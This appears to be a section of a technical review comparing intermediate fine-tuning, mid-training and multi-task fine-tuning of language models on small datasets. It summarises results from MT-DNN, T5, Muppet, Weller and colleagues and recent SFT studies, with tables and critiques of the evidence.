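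Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025), in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, ran a controlled test on models with 70 million to 1 billion weights. Some models saw only web text, while others switched partway through to a mixture that included specialised data. Every model trained on 128 billion tokens in total, so extra training steps can't explain differences between them. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on four small datasets, with five seeds each. The table gives held-out loss for the largest model.

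| SFT data | Examples | Web text only | Best mid-training mixture | Specialised data in that mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python code | 5,000 | 2.174 | 1.888 | 20% code |
| GSM8K | 7,500 | 0.942 | 0.851 | 12% mathematics |
| LIMA | 1,000 | 3.316 | 3.310 | 12% mathematics |
| SciQ (science questions) | 13,679 | 1.858 | 1.856 | 5% instructions or 20% general knowledge |

For Python, the 0.286 drop in loss means the model's typical probability for the correct next token was about a third higher, though a lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. The gains were large only when the specialised data matched a target unlike ordinary web text. LIMA, the smallest dataset, gained almost nothing, so a small dataset alone doesn't make mid-training worthwhile.

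Liu and colleagues also compared these mixtures with switching entirely to specialised data later in training. In a model with 160 million weights, the mixture gave a Python loss of 2.134, against 2.219 for pure code, even though the pure-code model trained on about twice as much code. They conclude that keeping general text in the mix is better. But the learning rate fell throughout training, so the pure-code model trained on its code at lower learning rates, which could explain some of the difference.

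Their explanation is that mid-training gives SFT a better starting point. They show that the rise in the loss on general text during SFT is at most

$$-\eta \sum_k \nabla J_P(\theta_k) \cdot \nabla J_T(\theta_k) + L_P\,\eta\,\big(J_T(\theta_0) - J_T^*\big),$$

where $J_P$ is the loss on general text, $J_T$ the loss on the target, $\eta$ the learning rate and $L_P$ a limit on the curvature of $J_P$. The sum is over the steps of SFT. The last term is smaller if the model starts closer to the lowest possible target loss $J_T^*$, so a model that has less left to learn should also forget less. This is only an upper limit, and it assumes plain gradient descent. In line with the idea, CKA showed that SFT changed the final layer less in models that had trained on code beforehand.

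Adding general text during fine-tuning can also help. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, fine-tuned models with 150 million weights on 4 million tokens of code, mathematics or instructions. Mixing in fresh web text lowered the loss on held-out target data. They estimate that getting the same improvement without the web text would require from 1.09 times as much target data (for code) to 1.87 times as much (for instructions). With Llama 3.1 8B, the same approach improved web navigation by up to 4.5% and question answering in Basque by 2%.

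### Is the benefit really less overfitting?

To show that fine-tuning on another task first reduces overfitting, researchers would need to compare models that fit the target task's training examples equally well. If the model fine-tuned on both tasks did better on held-out examples, it would have overfitted less. Phang and colleagues, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, and Chang and Lu did not make this comparison.

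Small datasets benefit most from fine-tuning on another task first, but that doesn't show why it helps. They are more prone to both overfitting and failed runs, and knowledge from elsewhere is more valuable when there are few examples to learn from.

In two cases, the training loss suggests that the first task helped for some reason other than reducing overfitting. RoBERTa fine-tuned on 160 WinoGrande examples without a first task didn't fit even those examples. And when Liu and colleagues trained a 410-million-weight model on Python, the version that had already trained on code started with a slightly lower training loss and kept that lead throughout. If its main advantage had been less overfitting, it should have done better on held-out examples without fitting the training examples better.

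Kotha and Liang's experiments come closest to supporting the overfitting account. In their ordinary fine-tuning runs, held-out loss rose when they repeated the target data too many times. Mixing in web text lowered the loss below what ordinary fine-tuning reached with the best number of repetitions. Less overfitting could explain this, but so could the model keeping more of the general knowledge that the target task needs. They mixed the extra data into fine-tuning instead of training on it beforehand, so the result may not carry over to intermediate fine-tuning.

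## Is it better to fine-tune on several tasks at once?

Fine-tuning one model on several tasks at once usually gives about the same accuracy as fine-tuning a separate model for each. It can greatly improve accuracy on a small dataset when the mixture includes a larger dataset for nearly the same task. In the most direct comparison of the two methods, multi-task fine-tuning usually beat intermediate fine-tuning when the target dataset was smaller than the other dataset. But it doesn't reliably prevent overfitting, and training on unrelated tasks together can lower accuracy.

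### How one model learns several tasks

In multi-task fine-tuning, all the tasks update the same shared weights. Liu, He and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Natural Language Understanding*, built a well-known version called MT-DNN. It gives every task in GLUE its own output layer on top of a single BERT. Each training step takes a batch from one task, computes that task's loss, and updates the shared layers along with that task's output layer. Over many steps, this approximately minimises a weighted sum of the tasks' losses,

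$$L = \sum_t w_t L_t,$$

where $w_t$ is how much task $t$ counts. If the training code picks task $t$ with probability $p_t$ at each step, then $p_t$ acts as the weight.

A generative model doesn't need a separate output layer for each task, because every task can use the same text format. For example, the prompt might contain a film review and ask whether it is positive, and the response would be "yes" or "no". *ExT5* (2021) put 107 English-language tasks, with a total of 18 million examples, into such a format.

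Different kinds of task can have losses of very different sizes. A model that guesses evenly between two labels has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69, while one that guesses evenly among 50,000 tokens has a loss of 10.8. *Muppet* (Aghajanyan, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) therefore divided each loss by the logarithm of the number of possible outputs, so that every task's loss starts at about 1.

### How often should the model see the small dataset?

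Suppose one task has 100,000 examples and another has 1,000. Proportional sampling picks each task in proportion to its size, and square-root sampling picks each in proportion to the square root of its size. The table compares the two methods over 101,000 draws.

| Sampling | Share of draws from the small task | Passes over the small task | Passes over the large task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 1.0% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
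| Square-root | 9.1% | 9.2 | 0.9 |
| Equal | 50% | 50.5 | 0.5 |

Proportional sampling may leave the small task undertrained, while equal sampling repeats its examples 50 times by the time the model has seen half of the large dataset. Proportional and square-root sampling are both cases of $p_t \propto N_t^{1/T}$, where $p_t$ is the probability of drawing from task $t$ and $N_t$ is its number of examples. Setting $T = 1$ gives proportional sampling, $T = 2$ gives square-root sampling, and a very large $T$ gives almost equal sampling. Another option is to sample proportionally but count the large dataset as if it had only 10,000 examples, which gives the small one 9.1% of the draws, the same share as square-root sampling.

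*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), which introduced Google's T5 model, compared these methods over the same number of training steps.

| Training | GLUE average | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, then fine-tuning | 83.3 | 80.9 |
| All tasks together, equal sampling | 76.1 | 76.5 |
| All tasks together, proportional with a cap of about 524,000 | 81.4 | 79.8 |
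| All tasks together, square-root sampling | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| All tasks together, then fine-tuning | 83.1 | 80.3 |

Equal sampling was clearly the worst. The other results are weaker evidence about fine-tuning, because the multi-task models learned the labelled tasks and the pretraining task together from the start. The GLUE baseline also wasn't single-task, since the researchers fine-tuned on all the GLUE datasets combined.

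Others have reached different conclusions about sampling. Aghajanyan and colleagues found that evening out dataset sizes always made things worse, causing severe overfitting and unstable training, so they kept the natural proportions. *Beyond Math, Code, and Logic* (2026) balanced the number of examples per task after larger datasets dominated its early SFT runs. The right choice probably depends on how long training lasts, because oversampling a small dataset does little harm if training ends before the model has seen each example many times.

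In *BERT and PALs*, Stickland and Murray (2019) trained one BERT-base model on eight GLUE tasks, adding a few small layers inside it for each task. The largest task had about 158 times as many examples as the smallest. They first sampled tasks in proportion to dataset size, then gradually reduced the influence of size so that no task dominated the end of training. The model roughly matched eight separately fine-tuned models with about a seventh of the weights. It scored 76.6% on RTE, against 70.1% for an ordinary BERT-large, and RTE scores rose as the tasks shared more of the model.

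### Why might sharing help, and why might it hurt?

The usual argument for training on several tasks at once is that it reduces overfitting, because each update to the shared layers has to serve more than one task. If a film-review classifier starts to treat a director's name as a sign of a good review, training on other tasks may push the shared layers away from that shortcut. This won't always work, because a large model has enough weights to learn a shortcut for one task without affecting the others, and the task's own output layer can also learn it.

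Gradients show when another task helps or hurts. Let $g_1$ be the gradient of the small task's loss and $g_2$ the gradient of the large task's loss. After an average step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$, the small task's loss changes by about

$$-\eta\,\big(p_1 \lVert g_1 \rVert^2 + p_2\, g_1 \cdot g_2\big).$$

Suppose $g_1$ has length 1 and square-root sampling gives the small task 1/11 of the draws. If the tasks are related and $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is 0.2, the small task's loss falls by 0.27$\eta$, three times as much as it would from its own examples alone. If the tasks conflict and $g_1 \cdot g_2$ is −0.2, the loss rises by 0.09$\eta$. With equal sampling, it would fall by 0.4$\eta$ despite the conflict. A small task can therefore suffer from conflict, too few draws, or both.

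Some training methods are designed to remove the conflict. PCGrad, for example, removes the part of each task's gradient that opposes another's. In one test on Llama-3.2-1B, *Adaptive Mutual Distillation for Balanced Multi-Task Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average score of 23.05 for ordinary multi-task SFT, 23.50 for PCGrad and 24.16 for FAMO, which adjusts the tasks' weights during training. The gains are small, so either conflicting gradients weren't the main problem or these methods don't handle them well.

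Training on many tasks doesn't stop the model from overfitting individual ones. Koh, Jeon and colleagues (2026), in *mSFT*, mixed ten tasks with 1,800 examples each and tracked held-out accuracy every quarter of an epoch. Qwen3-8B's accuracy peaked at epoch 1.25 on AQUA-RAT, a set of algebra problems, and at epoch 2.75 on SciQ. A single stopping point for the whole mixture is therefore too late for some tasks and too early for others.

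Their remedy is to train until held-out accuracy has peaked on at least one task, go back to the earliest peak, remove that task from the mixture, and continue with the rest. Across six models, this raised average accuracy from 61.9% to 63.7%, while training on the tasks one after another gave 59.7%. The researchers reported the best checkpoint on the same validation sets, which may favour their method because it uses those sets to make many decisions. Removing one task also shifted the best stopping points of the others by an average of 0.91 epochs, so the tasks affect one another.

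### Multi-task or intermediate fine-tuning?

Weller, Seppi and Gardner (2022), in *When to Use Multi-Task Learning vs Intermediate Fine-Tuning*, made the most direct comparison. They used DistilRoBERTa, a smaller version of RoBERTa, and all nine GLUE tasks, which gives 72 combinations of a target task and a supporting task. For each combination, they tried two methods:

- **Multi-task:** train on both tasks together, with five random seeds. The sampling adapts to the model's progress on each task.
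- **Intermediate:** train five models on the supporting task, choose the best, and fine-tune it on the target task with five new seeds.

The difference was statistically significant in 53 of the 72 combinations. In 49 of those 53 (92.5%), multi-task training was better when the target dataset was smaller than the supporting one, and intermediate fine-tuning was better when the target dataset was larger. Results with BERT were similar.

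Weller and colleagues then tested the rule with QNLI as the target, varying the amount of MNLI data from a third of QNLI's size to three times its size. Multi-task training improved relative to intermediate fine-tuning as MNLI grew, and the two methods were about equal when the datasets were the same size. The pattern was the same when they used only half of QNLI. This is good evidence that size itself matters, at least for that pair of datasets.

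The 92.5% figure overstates how dependable the rule is for small datasets. All four exceptions had a small target task. Three were on MRPC, and the fourth was RTE with MNLI as the supporting task, which is the best-known success of intermediate fine-tuning. The significance test also used a lenient 10% level, so about seven of the 72 comparisons would come out significant even if the methods never differed.

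The table shows average scores on some of the tasks. The first two rows average over all eight possible supporting tasks.

| Method | RTE | MRPC | CoLA | MNLI | Average of all nine tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate | 61.9 | 87.4 | 46.4 | 84.0 | 75.8 |
| Multi-task, two tasks | 66.0 | 87.4 | 52.7 | 80.8 | 77.3 |
| Whichever method the rule recommends | 66.5 | 87.3 | 52.1 | 84.0 | 78.3 |
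| Multi-task, all nine tasks | 67.4 | 85.4 | 35.8 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| Best supporting task and method | 76.0 | 90.2 | 56.5 | 84.3 | 80.7 |

For a small dataset, choosing the right supporting task matters more than choosing between the methods. On RTE, the rule averaged 66.5, while the best supporting task gave 76.0, although the researchers picked that task after seeing the scores. Training on all nine tasks was usually the worst option, but on RTE it did slightly better than the average pair, perhaps because the mixture always included MNLI.

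The study has no scores for DistilRoBERTa fine-tuned on the target task alone, so it can show which of the two methods is better, but not whether either beats ordinary fine-tuning. An earlier experiment by Phang and colleagues, which Weller and colleagues reproduce, includes that baseline. GPT scored 54.2% on RTE when fine-tuned on RTE alone, 68.6% when trained on MNLI and RTE together, and 70.4% when trained on MNLI first. Each figure comes from a single run, so the gap between the last two is only weak evidence that training on MNLI first is better.

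Nobody has established why the rule works. Weller and colleagues suggest that a large supporting task may move the weights too far for a small target dataset to make good use of them. That explanation fits poorly with the success of training on MNLI before RTE. Another possible explanation is that ten epochs on RTE take only about 200 updates with the batches of 128 examples used in their experiments, which may be too few for some runs to learn the task. Joint training with a large dataset takes many more updates and can include examples from the small dataset throughout.

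### What MT-DNN did for small datasets

MT-DNN trained BERT-large on all nine GLUE tasks together and then fine-tuned it on each task separately. The table compares MT-DNN with ordinary BERT-large on the test sets.

| Task | BERT-large | MT-DNN, before separate fine-tuning | MT-DNN, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 70.1 | 79.1 | 81.4 |
| MRPC (F1) | 89.3 | 90.1 | 91.1 |
| CoLA (correlation) | 60.5 | 58.9 | 62.5 |
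| MNLI (accuracy) | 86.7 | 86.5 | 86.7 |

RTE gained the most, while MNLI, a larger dataset for a similar task, gained nothing. MT-DNN also used a more elaborate output layer for sentence pairs, but that layer alone raised accuracy on RTE's development set only from 71.1% to 72.0%, while multi-task training raised it to 83.4%. Phang and colleagues' best run after first training on MNLI alone also scored 83.4%, so the other GLUE tasks may not have helped RTE.

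With multi-task training, the model did worse on CoLA until it was trained on that task separately. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to underfitting, because CoLA is small and unlike the other tasks. Fine-tuning on a target task after multi-task training is one way to correct this.

They also tested how well the model could learn a new dataset from very few examples, this time with BERT-base. Each result is the mean over five random samples of the training data.

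| Dataset | Training examples | BERT | MT-DNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciTail | 23 | 51.2% | 81.9% |
| SciTail | 235 | 82.2% | 88.3% |
| SciTail | 23,596 | 94.3% | 95.7% |
| SNLI | 549 | 52.5% | 82.1% |
| SNLI | 5,493 | 78.1% | 85.2% |
| SNLI | 549,367 | 91.0% | 91.5% |

SciTail and SNLI are the same kind of task as MNLI, so MT-DNN had already learned most of what it needed. This helps explain its 30-point gain over ordinary BERT with only 23 examples. BERT may also have had too little training. All 23 examples fit into one batch of 32, so the study's standard limit of five epochs would allow only five updates. The experiment shows that related knowledge helps when labels are scarce, but it provides little evidence about overfitting.

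### How many tasks are enough?

Muppet adds a stage of multi-task training between pretraining and fine-tuning. Aghajanyan and colleagues trained RoBERTa and BART, a model that can also generate text, on 46 datasets with 4.8 million examples, then fine-tuned them on each target task. Every update combined examples from many tasks, which worked much better than training on one dataset after another. They also used R3F, their earlier method for preventing representational collapse, in at least some of this training.

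RoBERTa-base's accuracy rose from 78.7% to 87.8% on RTE, from 90.2% to 91.7% on MRPC, and only from 87.6% to 88.1% on MNLI, all of which were in the mixture. Results on tasks outside it were less consistent. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 85.8% at spotting extremely partisan news but fell from 93.7% to 93.2% on part-of-speech tagging. BART's accuracy on HellaSwag, which was in the mixture, fell from 84.1% to 75.9%.

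To see how the number of tasks matters, the researchers trained seven versions of RoBERTa-base on 10 or more datasets each. With fewer than about 15 datasets, the extra stage gave worse results on most target tasks than ordinary fine-tuning. Results improved steadily as they added datasets past a turning point, which fell between 10 and 25 depending on the target task, except on RTE, where results improved from the start.

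This could explain why training on all nine GLUE tasks worked badly for Weller and colleagues. However, each larger mixture contained all the datasets in the smaller ones, so the improvement could come from which datasets were added or from the extra examples. MT-DNN improved results on several tasks with only nine datasets, so 15 aren't always necessary.

Models trained on the larger mixtures, of 34 or 40 datasets, also needed less target data than ordinary RoBERTa to reach a given accuracy on QNLI and CoLA, which the researchers left out of the mixture for this test. The T5 study also left each target task out of the multi-task stage. The average SuperGLUE score was 71.7, compared with 71.4 for ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, so training on the other tasks did not stop the model from learning a new one.

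### Instruction tuning as multi-task training

Instruction tuning extends this to hundreds or thousands of tasks. The Natural Instructions dataset, which *ADAPT* (2025) uses, has about 1,600 tasks written as instructions and responses. Training uses the ordinary next-token loss for all of them, so the instruction specifies the task. The SFT stage of a chat assistant is therefore usually multi-task fine-tuning, even when developers don't call it that.

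Variety seems to matter more than the number of examples. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025) chose 20,000 prompts from the FLAN collection to cover a wide range of tasks. In 54.3% of comparisons, GPT-4 Turbo preferred the resulting model's answers to those of a model trained on 90,000 random prompts. With 805 test prompts, that lead is about 2.5 standard errors, so it is probably real but small.

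The best mixture also depends on how the tasks interact. In *Learning Task Mixtures from Task Affinities*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a separate model on each task and compared the models' predictions to estimate which tasks were related. Using those relationships to set each task's share of the data worked better than equal or proportional shares for LLaMA-7B and Qwen2-7B.

### Do specialists beat one shared model?

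Among recent generative models, a model fine-tuned on one task is slightly more accurate at that task than a model fine-tuned on several, but much worse at everything else. In *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?*, Laskar, Fu and TN (2026) fine-tuned 13 models with 0.6 billion to 32 billion weights on eight customer-support tasks. The single-task and shared models had the same examples of each task, but the shared models also trained on the other tasks in their group.

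On the four public tasks, fully fine-tuned specialists led by an average of 1.2 points. On four private tasks, the two approaches were within 2.5 points of each other for 12 of the 13 models. Three of the eight datasets had fewer than 3,000 training examples. The table averages the scores of the seven models for which the study gives results on each task.

| Task | Training examples | Before fine-tuning | Specialist | Shared model |
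|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from help articles | 200 | 43.8 | 38.5 | 36.6 |
| Identifying the purpose of a call | 1,596 | 31.9 | 56.5 | 57.9 |
| Identifying the outcome of a call | 2,611 | 30.3 | 81.6 | 76.8 |

Fine-tuning one model on several tasks gave no consistent advantage on these small datasets. On the smallest, fine-tuning made the models worse, and adding over 56,000 examples from other tasks didn't prevent it. That dataset is a hard case because its training answers were simulated, while experts wrote its test answers. The score also measures only how many words an answer shares with the reference. Most of the gap on call outcomes comes from one model, Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 76.2% when fine-tuned on that task alone and 54.6% when fine-tuned on several.

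Models trained on a single task often failed on other tasks. A Qwen3-8B trained to choose chatbot responses scored 18.1 on the help-article questions, compared with 39.8 for the shared model. Training on the four public tasks one after another cut accuracy on the first task, identifying what a customer wants, from 99.5% to 25.9%.

In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found much the same on reasoning tasks when they used LoRA to fine-tune a model with 1.5 billion weights.

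| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0–83.1% | 34.9% | 31.0% | 15.0% |
| SFT on that subject only | 84.4% | 43.5% | 35.0% | 15.8% |
| SFT on all four together | 84.6% | 38.9% | 34.0% | 16.0% |
| SFT on all four in sequence | 78.2% | 31.1% | 9.0% | 14.3% |

The model trained on the mixture matched the specialists on three subjects but lost about half of the gain in science. Training on the subjects in sequence left the model worse than before on all four.

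Developers sometimes combine the two approaches. *Apriel-Nemotron-15B-Thinker* (2025) reports that mixed SFT caused interference but also useful transfer, such as from mathematics to coding. Its developers trained specialists that shared a common core of data, then averaged their weights. But when Laskar and colleagues merged specialists that were each trained on a single task, the merged model scored below one trained on all the tasks together.

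### What happens inside the model?

Most of the evidence on weights comes from comparing models that were each fine-tuned on one subject. Zhu, Jin and colleagues calculated the cosine similarity between the weight changes from SFT on different subjects. Its magnitude was typically between 0.1 and 1, and it was negative for some pairs, such as mathematics and code. Unrelated changes to millions of weights would have a similarity close to 0, so the changes for different subjects clearly overlapped. With reinforcement learning, the similarity was only about 0.00001, and training on the four subjects in sequence improved performance on all of them.

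They interpret the overlap in SFT as a source of conflict. But a positive cosine similarity means that two tasks move the weights in partly the same direction, which could just as well help both. It doesn't measure how one task's weight change affects the other task's loss, which determines whether the tasks conflict.

Intervention experiments give somewhat better evidence. *DPI* (2026) fine-tuned a model on each task separately, found the weights that each task changed most, and protected them while training on other tasks. This worked better than ordinary multi-task SFT, which suggests that some of the interference comes from tasks overwriting each other's most important weights. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) similarly limited interference between features inside Mistral-7B, which improved results on mixtures of four tasks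 across five seeds. Neither result shows that a model trained on several tasks arranges its label clusters differently from a model trained on one.

### The three approaches compared

| Approach | Data needed | Measured benefit on small datasets | Main risk | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla fine-tuning | Labelled examples of the target task | The baseline; with a corrected optimiser and longer training, BERT-large averages about 72% on RTE | Failed runs, or reliance on cues that don't carry over to other data | Strong for BERT-era encoders, with thousands of runs; thinner for large generative models, which researchers rarely train with many seeds |
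| Intermediate fine-tuning | The target data, plus a larger labelled dataset for a related task | MNLI first raises BERT-large's average on RTE from 69.5% to 81.8%; many other pairs of tasks show no gain or a loss | An unsuitable first task can lower accuracy or make later training fail | Strong that a closely related task helps; weak on whether it reduces overfitting |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | The target data and data for the other tasks, all available at once | MT-DNN raises RTE from 70.1% to 79.1% without separate fine-tuning; Laskar and colleagues find no consistent gain on three small datasets | Conflicts between tasks, and a small task that the model either neglects or repeats too often | Moderate; Weller and colleagues compare it thoroughly with intermediate fine-tuning, but only on GLUE and without a vanilla baseline |
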